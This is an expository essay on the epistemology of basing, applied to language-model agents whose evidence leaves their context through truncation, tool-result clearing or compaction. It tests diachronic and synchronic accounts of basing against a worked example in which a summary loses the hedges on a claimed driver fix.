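# Whether a language model agent's conclusions can be based on evidence it has lost from its context

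## What basing is, and how an agent loses its evidence

A language model agent is a computer program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps. At each step the model receives a text, called its context, and produces either a reply or a request to run a tool, such as a file reader or a web search. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the next step. Every model has a limit on the length of its context. A task that lasts for hours produces more text than the limit allows, so the harness removes older material. That material often includes the documents from which the agent drew its conclusions, and the agent keeps using those conclusions after the documents are removed.

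Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long argued about whether a person's belief can still be based on evidence they have forgotten. The same question arises for an agent whose evidence has left its context, though in the agent's case engineers can inspect much of what replaced it.

### The basing relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a reason and a belief when a person holds the belief for that reason. People can have excellent reasons for a belief but hold it for different ones. Gibbs (2019), in *Basing for the Bayesian*, illustrates this with John Turri's example of two jurors at a murder trial. Miss Knowit and Miss Not both listen closely and understand the evidence, which gives good reason to think the defendant guilty. Miss Knowit finds him guilty because of that evidence.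 Miss Not is unmoved by it and finds him guilty because he looks suspicious. They have the same evidence and reach the same verdict, but only Miss Knowit's verdict is based on the evidence.

Gibbs also tells the story in probabilities. Both jurors become certain of the evidence, both thought beforehand that guilt was very likely given such evidence, and both end with the same high confidence in guilt. Each has therefore updated just as the probability calculus requires. A record of what each juror learned and how confident she became would not reveal which of them is which; for that one has to know what moved her. It follows that an agent's conclusion can fit the evidence it once read without being based on that evidence. ("Conclusion" here means a claim that an agent asserts or acts on, which leaves open whether agents have beliefs in the full sense.)

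Basing is easily confused with justification. Epistemologists call a belief propositionally justified when the person has good reason to hold it, and doxastically justified when the person also holds it for such a reason. Both jurors have propositional justification, but only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification. On the usual view, a doxastically justified belief must be based on a reason, but a belief can be based on something without being doxastically justified, as Miss Not's verdict is based on the defendant's face.

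A person may cite reasons other than the ones her belief is based on. If the judge asked Miss Not for her reasons and she recited the testimony, she would be giving a good reason for the verdict but a false account of how she reached it. An agent's explanation of its own conclusion calls for the same caution, because the model produces it, like all its output, from the context it has when someone asks.

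### How evidence leaves the context

A language model keeps no memory of a task between steps, so the harness sends it the accumulated history at every step. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026), a survey not yet peer-reviewed, writes the model's input at step t as C_t = Φ(H_t), where H_t is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results so far, and Φ is the rule the harness uses to build the context from it. The simplest rule strings everything together. Tool results then take up most of the context. The survey cites a measurement on one coding agent in which they made up about 84 per cent of an average turn. That figure comes from a single set-up, but it explains why the things an agent has read are the first candidates for removal. Eviction is the removal of evidence from the context by any means.

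The crudest way for an agent to lose evidence is truncation, in which the harness cuts the history to a maximum length and discards the rest. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that a user who does not compress a growing history can only truncate it or end the task early. When a document is cut, the only trace of it is whatever the agent wrote about it in the messages that remain.

A harness can instead remove only the tool results and replace them with placeholders. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes such a feature for Claude models. By default, once the input passes 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the service clears the oldest tool results first and keeps the three most recent. The tool calls also stay by default, so the context still shows that the agent opened a certain file, but not what the file contained. Developers can exempt particular tools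 from clearing. Anthropic's rationale is that old results "are no longer needed once Claude has processed them". That is true only if the model's later text has captured everything the rest of the task will require from them, and nobody can be sure of that when the results are cleared.

Compaction goes further and replaces a long stretch of history with a summary, which the model itself usually writes. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, developers can request the summary when they choose or have the service write one when the input reaches a set length, and either way they can keep the last few turns word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide from the first half of 2026, gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. The service then drops every message before the summary. OpenAI offers a similar service in which the developer sets the threshold, and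 the company's example uses 200,000 tokens. Other harnesses compact when a set share of the context window is in use. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives a default of 90 per cent for Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, and Docker gives the same default for its own agent.

What survives in the summary depends a good deal on the instructions the model is given for writing it. In that guide's default prompt, Anthropic asks for "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." In a longer prompt, supplied with its software kit for developers, it asks for discoveries, errors and how the agent resolved them, and decisions with their rationale. In neither prompt does it ask where a finding came from or how certain it was. The result is visible in the documentation's sample summary, which condenses the analysis of 52 files into two or three thousand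 tokens and lists "Test coverage at 67%" among its "important discoveries" without indicating which file or test run supplied the number. Developers can write prompts that require sources, and some surely do, but under the defaults the model decides whether to include them.

Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, had four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters summarise histories of increasing length. When the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to about 98,000 tokens, the average summary only tripled, to about 3,000 tokens, or 3 per cent of the input. All four models are fairly small by current standards, and a stronger one might write fuller summaries, but it would still have to leave out most of the text because the purpose of compaction is to shorten it.

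A long task can go through compaction several times, and each summary then becomes material for the next. *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) demonstrates this with an agent that handles five customer complaints. The threshold is set very low, so compaction happens twice. The first summary gives one customer's full tracking number, which was reported invalid, and records that another customer received a Yellow Widget Lite instead of a Green Device Max. The second summary omits the number and describes the mix-up only as "wrong item received". Nothing in it is false, and the agent had finished with both complaints. But the early tickets had left the context by then, so the second summary's only source for them was the first.

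Finally, the agent or the harness can write material to an external store, such as a file or a database. When clearing is near, Anthropic's service warns the model to save what is important to its memory files, and Inspect can issue a similar warning before compaction. The store may hold the original text, with only a path or web address left in the context, or a note in the agent's own words. In the survey's terms, eviction is recoverable when a pointer to the full text remains and lossy when it doesn't. Some stored material returns to the context without a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps notes from earlier sessions in a file, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it, whichever comes first, into each new conversation.

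### An agent that recommends version 2.3

Suppose an agent has to find out why requests to a web service are timing out. Early on, it reads a log of 412 requests, of which 37 timed out. Of those 37, 31 had gone through a component called driver X. The agent also reads a message in which an engineer says the driver is "probably fixed in 2.3, not tested". When the context fills, the harness compacts it into a summary that includes the line "driver X causes the timeouts; fixed in 2.3". Fifty steps later, the agent recommends upgrading to version 2.3 "because the log shows it".

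The line in the summary is stronger than anything the agent read. How strongly the count of 31 out of 37 implicates driver X depends on how much of the traffic went through it. If 345 of the 412 requests did, the timeout rate was about 9 per cent both with and without the driver, and the count gives no particular reason to suspect it. The summary also omits "probably" and "not tested" from the engineer's remark. The stated ground is wrong too, because the information about version 2.3 came from the message, not the log.

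The recommendation may still be good advice. Version 2.3 may well fix the timeouts, and the log and the message together gave the agent some reason to suggest trying it. Whether they gave it enough reason is a question about justification. Accounts of basing disagree about whether the recommendation is *based on* the log and the message or on the line that replaced them.

What the agent keeps depends on the harness. A harness that cleared only old tool results would have removed the log but kept the engineer's message word for word, provided that message had arrived as an ordinary user message. The agent would then have had the hedged guess about version 2.3 in its context, but no figures.

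### Why the record screens off the evidence

Later arguments about the case rely on a structural fact about how agents work. Let E be the evicted evidence, m the surviving record (everything in the context that derives from E, such as the line in the summary), and C the event that the agent draws the conclusion. If the model receives nothing but text, then

P(C | E, m) = P(C | m).

Given the record m, the evidence E makes no further difference to the probability of the conclusion C. Statisticians say that m screens off E from C.

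Kang and colleagues write the agent's next action as a function of the history so far and the latest observation, with the model's parameters and standing instructions fixed. When the history grows past a threshold, a compressor shortens it, and the shortened version replaces the original in the function. If the compressor reduces two different histories to the same text, the model receives identical input in both cases from then on, so it gives the same probability to every possible output. Any randomness in how the system picks among those outputs is independent of the lost text. So once m and the rest of the context are fixed, varying E does not change the probability of C.

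The equation does not say that the evidence had no influence. Its influence runs through the record:

P(C | E) = Σ P(m | E) · P(C | m), where the sum is over every record m that the compressor might have written.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the summariser drops the hedge 60 per cent of the time when the engineer's message reads "not tested", and would write the same unhedged line 95 per cent of the time if the message read "tested, works". Suppose the agent then recommends the upgrade 80 per cent of the time when it has the unhedged line and 20 per cent of the time when it has a hedged one. The overall chance of a recommendation is 56 per cent with the untested fix and 77 per cent with the tested one, so the evidence affects the outcome. But once the unhedged line is in the context, the chance is 80 per cent whichever message the engineer sent.

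Treating the record as a matter of chance in this way is realistic. When Cim and colleagues ran the same summarisation ten times on the same input, the summaries differed in length and content, and they differed more for the longest inputs than for short ones. Two copies of an agent that read the same log can therefore have different records of it.

The equation also holds only if m includes everything that still carries information about E. If the agent wrote "driver X again" in a recent turn that the harness kept, m must include those words as well as the summary.

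### Traces other than readable text

The derivation assumed that the model receives only text. In practice, lost evidence can affect later outputs in other ways, some better documented than others.

Some information about deleted evidence could survive in the model's internal states. While a model processes a text, it computes numerical states for each token, and providers cache these to avoid computing them again. The states for a later passage depend on everything before it, so a system that deleted the log but kept the states of the sentences after it would preserve some information about the log outside the text. Large commercial services generally don't work this way. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, Claude Code reuses stored states only for an unchanged opening stretch of the request and processes everything again when the opening changes. Anthropic also warns developers that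 clearing tool results invalidates the cache. Some systems do compress internal states. *Context Compression for Long-Horizon AI Agents* describes methods that replace passages with learned vectors and others that discard part of the stored states. These methods require direct access to the model, so people who use a closed model through a provider's interface can't apply them.

Opaque compaction items are harder to assess. OpenAI's service returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that the company calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to company documentation quoted by a contributor to *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users' messages stay verbatim, while a single item replaces the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and reasoning and "preserves the model's latent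 understanding". Neither text makes clear whether the item holds an ordinary summary, copied passages or something other than text. The screening-off result still applies if the item counts as part of m, but an outsider cannot read the item to check whether it contains the 31 timeouts or the words "not tested".

A related difficulty is that a model's reasoning can stay in the context after the tool result it had in view is gone. Claude models can write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to each block of it, and the developer's program passes these blocks back on later turns. On the company's recent models, the blocks remain valid when the server clears tool results. Anthropic's *preserved thinking* states that on Claude Fable 5.1, if the developer's own program changes earlier turns, the service rejects the request or, if the developer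 chooses, drops the affected blocks. For the driver X agent, the way the log is removed could therefore determine whether a thought it prompted, such as "31 of 37, but how much traffic is that?", stays in the context.

Files are the best documented of these routes. Under Anthropic's context editing, the developer's program keeps the full history even though the model no longer receives it, and the log itself is presumably still on a disk. A file that nothing loads has no effect on what the model writes next. Once the agent opens it again, its text is back in the context and the evidence is no longer lost. It is disputed whether the evidence counts as the agent's own before then, while the agent could retrieve it but hasn't.

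The agent may also have changed its environment. In the formal description Kang and colleagues use, an action alters the state of the environment, and later observations come from the altered state. The driver X agent, for example, might have switched one server to a different driver while the log was still in view. Fifty steps later, it might notice that this server has fewer timeouts than the others. The lost log would then have affected the conclusion through a new observation that was not in the summary. Such traces must be common, since Anthropic recommends compaction for tasks whose products "persist outside the conversation", among other things.

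The equation holds again in each of these cases if m includes the extra trace. In this broad form, it also holds for people, because what someone learned years ago can affect what they think today only through the present state of their brain and surroundings. The agent is unusual because so much of the intermediary is often a few lines of text, which an engineer can read, compare with the original, or replace with another version to see what changes. The equation also does not settle what the conclusion is based on. A cause can act through an intermediate step and still be a cause, and showing that a reason cannot do the same takes a further argument.

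### The rival answers

Fifty steps later, the log and the message are gone from the agent's context, and accounts of basing differ on what its recommendation of version 2.3 is based on. On a diachronic account, the recommendation can still be based on the log and the message, provided that the right history connects it to them. On a synchronic account, it can be based only on what the agent has at the time, which is the line in the summary and whatever else is then in the context. Four other accounts describe the basis in different terms. They disagree most sharply over whether the summary is faithful to what the agent read, whether the recommendation would change if that evidence were different, and whether the agent still has a log that it could reopen.

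## The diachronic account: a conclusion can rest on evidence that is gone

Most people believe that tigers are native to Asia, but few can remember how they learned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to motivate the view that a belief can be based on the reason that first caused it, even after the believer has lost that reason. It would be odd if these people stopped being justified in their belief when they forgot the schoolbook or documentary they learned it from. If their belief is still based on that source, an agent's recommendation might still be based on a log that is no longer in its context.

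In *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism*, Goldman gives a stricter version of the case. A man called Ichabod came to believe a proposition Q on excellent evidence. Ten years later he has forgotten all of that evidence and has learned nothing new for or against Q, but he still believes it firmly. Goldman stipulates that none of Ichabod's other beliefs gives him adequate evidence either way. He also sets the case at a moment when Ichabod isn't thinking about Q, so that no experience of seeming to remember it can serve as evidence. Goldman holds that the belief is still justified, and says one could perhaps call it "based on" the old, forgotten evidence.

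Goldman doesn't argue for that remark, but we can easily build an argument from the usual view that a doxastically justified belief must be based on a reason. Ichabod's belief is doxastically justified, so it is based on a reason. Nothing he has now is an adequate reason for it, so the reason must be something he had before.

Each step is open to challenge. One could deny that Ichabod's belief is justified, though Goldman warns that most of what people know would then be unjustified too, since they are thinking about very little of it at any moment. One could also deny that a justified belief always needs a reason. Goldman himself could do this, because he is a reliabilist and explains justification by the reliability of the process that forms or keeps a belief. Or one could say that Ichabod is a very unusual case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory*,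 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman point out that ordinary people who lose their original evidence have plenty of other support, such as their general experience that their memory is fairly accurate. Goldman accepts that this may well be the typical case but replies that others are possible. His reply preserves the Ichabod example but weakens the tiger example, because the ordinary believer may now hold the belief for one of these other reasons.

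### What starts a belief and what keeps it in place

The tiger example relies on a distinction between originating and sustaining causes. An originating cause brings a belief into existence, and a sustaining cause keeps it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sustaining cause to the rope that holds up a hanging plant. By extension, an originating cause is like the person who hung the plant, who may have left the house years ago. The schoolbook originated the tiger belief, and something in the believer's present state of mind sustains it.

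Many philosophers of basing accept a causal condition that allows either kind. Schönherr formulates it as the thesis that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason is part of the belief's causal history, which can be long. *A historical theory of believing for reasons*, a Washington University in St. Louis abstract for a philosophy talk, makes a stronger claim. It defines the state of believing something for a reason by the act of coming to believe it in a particular way. On that theory, whether a person believes something for a reason depends on how they came to believe it, which later forgetting can't change.

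The driver X agent fits this pattern less easily than Ichabod does. The model had the evidence in its context when it concluded "driver X causes the timeouts; fixed in 2.3", and that line then survived as Ichabod's belief did. But the later recommendation is a new conclusion, which the agent never held while it had the evidence. To connect the recommendation to the log, a diachronic account has to cover chains of reasons as well as beliefs that persist.

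### Swain's definition

Marshall Swain gave a definition in 1981 that covers both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement of it, a person S's belief that h is based on a set of reasons R at a time t when:

1. S believes that h at t; and
2. for every reason r in R there is some time, either t itself or earlier, such that
   - (i) S has or had r at that time; and
   - (ii) S's having r then is a cause of S's believing h at t, or is a cause of S's having some further reason that leads to the belief, and so on along the chain.

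Swain also allows a belief to be based on a reason that didn't cause it, as long as the reason would have caused it had the actual causes been missing. He wanted this to cover the case of a lawyer who finds a sound proof of his client's innocence but can believe in that innocence only because of his faith in tarot cards. Joseph Tolliver objected that a student who calculates a pendulum's period from its measured length would then count as basing her belief about the length on her belief about the period, which is backwards. This dispute doesn't affect an agent whose evidence did influence its conclusion.

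The words "or earlier" and "or had" allow the account to cover lost evidence. Suppose the agent reads the log at step 5 and the message at step 8, the harness compacts the context at step 40, and the agent recommends version 2.3 at step 90. Clause 1 holds if a recommendation counts as a belief, or if we read "believes" as "concludes". Clause 2(i) holds for the log because the agent had it at step 5 and doesn't need to still have it at step 90. Swain allows perceptual states as well as beliefs to serve as reasons, so having the log in its context was enough. Clause 2(ii) holds because the log and the message helped cause the line in the summary, which helped cause the recommendation.

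By this definition, the recommendation is based on the log, the message and the line together. A defender of the diachronic account can therefore accept that the line is part of the basis, but not that it is all of it. The screening-off result from the previous section is also consistent with the account, because the last link in any causal chain screens off the earlier ones, and Swain still counts the earlier links as part of the basis.

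However, the definition doesn't require the content of the evidence to be preserved. Suppose the summariser had garbled the message into "2.3 breaks driver X" and the agent had then advised against upgrading. The message would still be a cause of the summary line, and the line a cause of the advice, so by Swain's clauses the advice would be based on a message that supported upgrading. This isn't absurd, since people sometimes base beliefs on things they have misread, but it shows that a conclusion can descend causally from evidence that doesn't support it.

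### What memory has to preserve

Most philosophers who discuss forgotten evidence add a claim about preservation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines preservationism as the view that if someone is justified in believing p at one time and retains that belief in memory until a later time, then the belief is *prima facie* justified at the later time, meaning justified unless something counts against it. The view concerns justification, but it fits well with the diachronic account of basing, because if the old justification carries over, it is natural to think that the old basis does too.

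The argument for this view that comes closest to an agent's situation is Tyler Burge's. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, treats it as arguably the best defence of the view, though he rejects it. Burge starts from long arguments, in which a person proves a premise, moves on, and later uses the premise to reach a conclusion without going through its proof again. If memory kept the premise but not her entitlement to it, Burge says, she would have to prove it again before continuing, and no long argument would be finished. He concludes that memory must preserve her entitlement along with the premise, and that this can't depend on keeping the original proof in mind, because she would then lose the entitlement as soon as she forgot the proof. Burge later extended the claim to beliefs that people retain outside any argument.

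A conclusion may inherit its standing from its premises, so that the premises must have some standing when the thinker reuses them, but McGrath doubts that this must be their *original* standing. Someone asked about a lemma she proved last week may well answer "I proved it last week", which is a different ground from the proof.

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, gives an example that counts against this alternative. Tamati is proving a new result, M, and at one stage he uses Fermat's Little Theorem, which he remembers: for any natural number n and prime p, nᵖ leaves the same remainder as n on division by p. Intuitively, he comes to know M by pure reasoning. But if his premise were "I seem to remember this theorem", M would rest on a contingent fact about his own psychology. Weatherson concludes that the premise is the theorem itself. Similarly, when the driver X agent's summary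 contains "driver X causes the timeouts", the agent reasons, at least on the surface, from a claim about a driver. It may never consider the separate premise "My summary contains a claim about a driver".

Weatherson's other argument is about two people who are exactly alike in the present. The guardians of Shangri La offer each traveller Vegemite or Marmite on toast. Sati chooses Vegemite, and they send her up by the mountain path. Joe chooses Marmite, which the guardians dislike, so they toss a coin for his route. He loses, goes by the sea, and on arrival receives false memories of having chosen Vegemite and come by the mountains. Sati and Joe now have the same apparent memories. Weatherson judges that Sati knows she came by the mountains and that Joe shouldn't be at all confident that he did, a difference that nothing in their present states of mind can explain.

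We can construct the same pair with two agents whose contexts match word for word, including the line about driver X. The first agent's summariser wrote that line from the log and the message, while a fault in the harness copied the second agent's line from a different customer's task. The two agents are equally likely to recommend version 2.3. On the diachronic account, only the first agent's recommendation is based on a log it read, and an engineer who found the fault would surely want to draw that distinction.

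Weatherson's view nonetheless supports the diachronic account only in part. He thinks that when a person learns a fact, the fact itself becomes evidence and stays evidence, but the perceptions through which the person learned it do not. On his view, the agent's evidence at step 90 would be that driver X causes the timeouts, and the log would matter only because it determines whether the agent was ever entitled to believe that. He also requires that the person *knew* the fact at the earlier time, and nobody in the driver X story ever knew that version 2.3 fixes anything.

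David Owens, another preservationist, holds that memory keeps a belief in place with a force proportional to the strength of the evidence for it. He contrasts this with a case in which someone prone to groundless jealousy concludes, in a calm moment and on good evidence, that their partner is faithful, and then has a hypnotist fix the belief in place. If the hypnosis would have worked just as well without the evidence, Owens argues, it has replaced the evidence's influence instead of preserving it, and the old evidence can no longer justify the belief. By that standard, a summariser that wrote "fixed in 2.3" whatever the engineer had said would resemble the hypnotist. The invented summariser of the previous section, which kept the hedge four times in ten, is harder to classify because it falls between the hypnotist and memory.

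### Two diners and a cleared slate

Thomas Kelly objects to preservationism, but his pair of cases has done the most to persuade people that some historical view must be right. His *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016) discusses Goldman's claim that no theory confined to the present moment can adequately account for memory. The cases concern two people working out a 20 per cent tip.

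The first diner's bill is $15.50. To work out a 20 per cent tip, she takes 10 per cent, which is $1.55, and doubles it to get $3.10. The second diner's bill is $13.50, so the right tip is $2.70, but she makes a mistake and also arrives at $3.10. Just as they finish, both forget the amount of their bills. They now have the same belief about the tip and are alike in every psychological respect that matters. Kelly holds that only the first is justified in thinking that 20 per cent of her bill is $3.10. If he is right, the difference in justification comes from how each diner reached her belief. Defenders of the synchronic account reject his verdict.

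The diners are a better model for an agent than Ichabod is, because they lose their evidence partway through a task and keep an intermediate result. An agent's summary could contain the line "31 of the 37 timeouts went through driver X" whether the agent counted correctly or miscounted a log in which the true figure was 21.

The second diner's belief is unjustified, but it is still based on her bill, because she looked at $13.50 and reasoned badly from it. An error along the way makes a belief unjustified without changing what it is based on, which matters for an agent whose summaries lose qualifications.

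Goldman gives a more general reason for counting past evidence. He argued in 2009 that if justification never carried over from one moment to the next, the result would be a "continual clearing of the justificational slate", and people would have far fewer justified beliefs than anyone supposes. This warning has less force for agents, because the problem is sharpest for beliefs that someone has stored but isn't thinking about. An agent's summary stays in its context, so something that could support the conclusion is always present. But compaction does remove the original support. Without carry-over, a conclusion that rested on a log at step 39 would rest on a dozen words of summary at step 41, even if the agent had learned nothing in between.

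Jennifer Carr has defended the related claim that some requirements of rationality are fundamentally diachronic, meaning that they govern how a person's opinions at one time relate to those at another. She accepts that this requires giving up at least a strong form of internalism, the idea that rationality depends only on what is within the thinker's present perspective. In the running example, an agent might recommend version 2.3 at step 90, version 2.2 at step 91 and version 2.3 again at step 92, with no new information. Each recommendation might be defensible on its own, but the sequence seems wrong. Such requirements don't by themselves settle what a conclusion is based on, but anyone who accepts them rejects the principle that only the present can matter.

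### What an agent would need

Together, these arguments suggest that an agent's conclusion is based on evidence no longer in its context when the surviving record was derived from that evidence and preserves its relevant content through a suitable process.

Requiring descent excludes conclusions that match the evidence only by coincidence. A model may have learned in training that a well-known driver causes timeouts, and it may write this into a summary without using the log. The summary would then agree with the log without being based on it, much as Miss Not's verdict agreed with the testimony.

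How much content must survive is less clear. Preservationism, taken literally, requires the same proposition at both times, and few summaries could meet that standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty about people, because psychologists now think that memory routinely alters what it stores. If it does, preservationism may apply to few beliefs. "Fixed in 2.3" is a stronger claim than the engineer's, so preservationism doesn't apply to it. Frise separates preservationism from anti-generativism, the thesis that memory never creates justification. If anti-generativism is also true, and the summary is a kind of memory, then dropping "not tested" can't have created a justification that the message never gave.

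The standard should be lower for basing alone. The first diner keeps only a figure derived from her bill, which is enough for basing. The second keeps a figure that the bill didn't even support. A diachronic theorist should say that the recommendation of version 2.3 is based on the engineer's message, but badly, because the agent treats a guess as a finding. The connection must fail somewhere between a lost hedge and complete garbling, but no one has said exactly where.

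The causal route matters because not every cause of a belief is a basis for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills hot tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. His belief that he sees Sylvia helped to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it isn't one of his reasons for believing it. Philosophers call such a causal chain deviant.

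A call to a summariser looks like it could be a deviant link, since the harness makes the call when a token count passes a threshold and the agent may have no say in it. John Turri argues in *Believing For a Reason* that a person believes something for a reason if and only if the reason causes the belief without deviance. Roughly, the causation is not deviant when it manifests at least some of the person's cognitive traits, which are dispositions or habits of forming and keeping beliefs, such as taking experience at face value or drawing a certain kind of inference. The whole causal relation has to manifest such a trait. In the tea case, some single links may do so, but the whole passage from Sylvia to the sore leg does not.

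An ordinary compaction passes this test fairly easily if models have cognitive traits at all. The model reads the log and the message and condenses them into a claim, which is close to drawing an inference. Later it takes the claim at face value and builds on it. In going from the evidence to the recommendation, the model manifests a general habit of extracting findings and acting on them. Even dropping the hedge may manifest a habit, though a bad one, since Turri's condition, as roughly stated, does not require the trait to be good.

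Other causal routes from evidence to a conclusion don't make the conclusion based on that evidence. A log may be so long that it triggers compaction, and the summariser may then invent the claim about version 2.3. The log helped to cause the recommendation, but only by its length, so the case is like the spilled tea. Or the harness may cut a message at a fixed number of characters, so that "fixed in 2.3 only for Linux" becomes "fixed in 2.3". Here the content partly shaped the record, but a character limit removed the qualification, and it is hard to see that removal as the exercise of anyone's cognitive trait. Whether a compaction was deviant therefore depends on which features of the evidence shaped the record, and isn't settled by the fact that a program started the process.

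A harness can also pass the summary to a different model. If the traits must belong to the agent that later draws the conclusion, we need to know whether the two models count as parts of one agent. Turri devised the condition for people, who rarely face this problem.

### Whether a lost reason can still be one's reason

The main objection to the diachronic account is that a person's reasons must be things she still has. Someone who has forgotten the evidence can't consult it, cite it or weigh it against anything new, so it seems wrong to call it the reason for which she *now* believes. Keith Korcz defines basing so that it applies only to reasons the person possesses at the time, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, rules out a belief based on a reason that is gone.

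In McGrath's first example, you believe that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. You got this from your six-year-old son, whom you had good reason to doubt, and you have since forgotten where it came from. A preservationist might say that your belief isn't rational now because it is still based on that poor testimony. McGrath finds this highly questionable, because the testimony no longer helps sustain your belief, and you would have no reason to change your mind if someone undermined it. In his second example, a family friend once told you that Florence Nightingale pushed for medical reforms during the Crimean War, and you have forgotten that he was the source. If you now learn that he is unreliable, you have no reason to give up the belief, because you have no idea that it came from him.

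An agent can be in this position. Suppose it learns at step 80 that the logs from that server are corrupt. If its summary contains "driver X causes the timeouts" without any provenance (a recorded link from the claim to its source), the agent has no reason to connect the corrupt logs with the claim about the driver, and it will still recommend the upgrade.

A defender of the diachronic account can reply that the objection treats two questions as one. McGrath himself later distinguished a belief's historical justification from a person's justification for retaining it, in *The justification of memory beliefs*. Owens had drawn a similar distinction between the rationality of a belief, which depends on the past, and the rationality of the believer, which depends only on the present. The Nightingale case shows that you may reasonably keep the belief, but not that the belief is as well founded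 as it seemed. Somebody who knew both that the friend was unreliable and that the belief came from him would trust it less and cite its source as the reason. Likewise, an engineer with the saved history can trace the agent's line to the corrupt log and withdraw the recommendation, though the agent itself had no reason to. The engineer is then treating the log as the basis for the recommendation.

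The reply explains well where the conclusion came from, but accepting it means conceding that the lost evidence no longer guides the agent, and for many purposes one wants to know what guides the agent now. The reply also depends on the later conclusion belonging to the same course of reasoning as the earlier reading. Burge's thinker and Tamati are each one person throughout, so their cases apply to the agent only if whatever recommends version 2.3 at step 90 is the same reasoner that read the log at step 5.

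## The synchronic account: a conclusion rests only on what the agent has now

On a synchronic account, the agent's recommendation of version 2.3 at step 90 is based only on what is in its context at that step, including the line "driver X causes the timeouts; fixed in 2.3". It makes no difference whether the same reasoner read the log at step 5.

The synchronic account has practical appeal. If a person holds a belief for a reason, taking that reason away should put the belief at risk. An engineer who wants the agent to stop recommending the upgrade has to change the line in the summary. Correcting the log on the disk won't help, because the model no longer receives it. For a given summary line, the log makes no further difference to what the agent concludes. But this screening off doesn't by itself settle what the conclusion is based on, so a synchronist needs some reason to count only the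 last step as the basis.

### McCain's definition

The problem of deviant causal chains may supply that reason. In one such chain, seeing Sylvia caused a man to spill tea, which caused him to believe that his leg hurt. In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) tries to exclude such cases with James Woodward's theory of causation. An intervention on X is an idealised experimental change that sets the value of X and affects other things only through X. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in a stable way.

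McCain needs two narrower notions:

- X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while every other variable in the set stays fixed at some value.
- X is an *actual cause* of Y if changing X from the value it really has would change Y from the value it really has, while the direct causes of Y that lie off the path from X to Y stay fixed. Their fixed values need not be the real ones, but they must be values that would have left Y as it was.

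He illustrates the difference with a fire. A saboteur plants an incendiary device in a room full of oxygen, but the device fails. The wiring then short-circuits and makes a spark, which starts a fire. The spark is both an actual cause and a direct cause of the fire. The short circuit is an actual cause, because without it there would have been no fire, but it isn't a direct cause, because changing the wiring does nothing once the presence or absence of the spark is fixed. The device isn't an actual cause, because it failed, but it is a direct cause, because in a room without sparks it would determine whether a fire started.

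Suppose a woman believes p at a time t and has a set of reasons, R. On McCain's definition, she bases the belief on R exactly when three things are true at t:

1. each reason in R is a direct cause of her believing p;
2. each reason in R is an actual cause of her believing p; and
3. she would still believe p if every direct cause outside R were absent and each reason in R stayed as it is.

The last condition deals with mixed motives. Suppose someone has good evidence for p and also badly wants p to be true. Her belief is based on the evidence if the evidence would have been enough to produce it without the wish. If she needed the wish as well, her belief isn't based on the evidence in the way that justified belief requires. For basing in general, where the basis may be a bad reason or no reason at all, McCain requires only a direct and actual cause.

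In the driver X case, the log stands where the short circuit stands and the summary line where the spark does. With the made-up figures used earlier, replacing the unhedged line with a hedged one lowers the chance of a recommendation from 80 to 20 per cent. Changing the log while the line stays fixed leaves the chance at 80 per cent. The log is therefore an actual cause at most, and the recommendation is based on the line. (The user's request for advice is also a direct cause, since without it the agent would have recommended nothing. But the request is a reason to answer, not a reason to think that version 2.3 will help, so it is best treated as fixed.)

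The requirement of directness also excludes seeing Sylvia as a basis in the tea case. If the pain in the man's leg is held fixed, seeing her makes no difference to whether he believes that his leg hurts. A synchronist can therefore argue that we need the rule that excludes the log anyway, to handle cases like this one. That argument has some force but isn't decisive, because Turri's condition gives the same result in the tea case and still allows the log to be a basis.

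Another advantage of McCain's definition is that it assigns a basis to a belief *at a time*. Miss Not, the juror who convicted because the defendant looked suspicious, might appreciate the testimony a week later and hold her belief because of it from then on. On McCain's account, her belief is badly based during the trial and well based once she holds it because of the testimony. A theory that determines a belief's basis by how the belief began can't describe this improvement as easily.

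### Sally's chain of inferences

In McCain's most useful example for lost evidence, a woman called Sally believes p, and that if p then q, so she infers q. She also believes that if q then t, so she infers t. For instance, p could be that today is a public holiday, q that the bank is closed, and t that she can't pay in a cheque.

Her belief that the bank is closed is a direct cause of her conclusion about the cheque, but her belief about the holiday isn't. If she lost the belief about the holiday but still believed that the bank was closed, she would still think she couldn't pay in the cheque. On McCain's definition, t is therefore based on q and on "if q then t", while q is based on p and on "if p then q". But t isn't based on p, so basing isn't transitive.

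Sally might well answer "it's a holiday" if someone asked why she can't pay in her cheque. McCain accounts for this by saying that her belief about the cheque still depends on her belief about the holiday. The cheque belief can be justified only if her belief that the bank is closed is justified, and that belief needs a good basis of its own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the cheque belief is dependent on the holiday belief even if it isn't based on it. Likewise, the driver X recommendation is based on the summary and only depends on the log.

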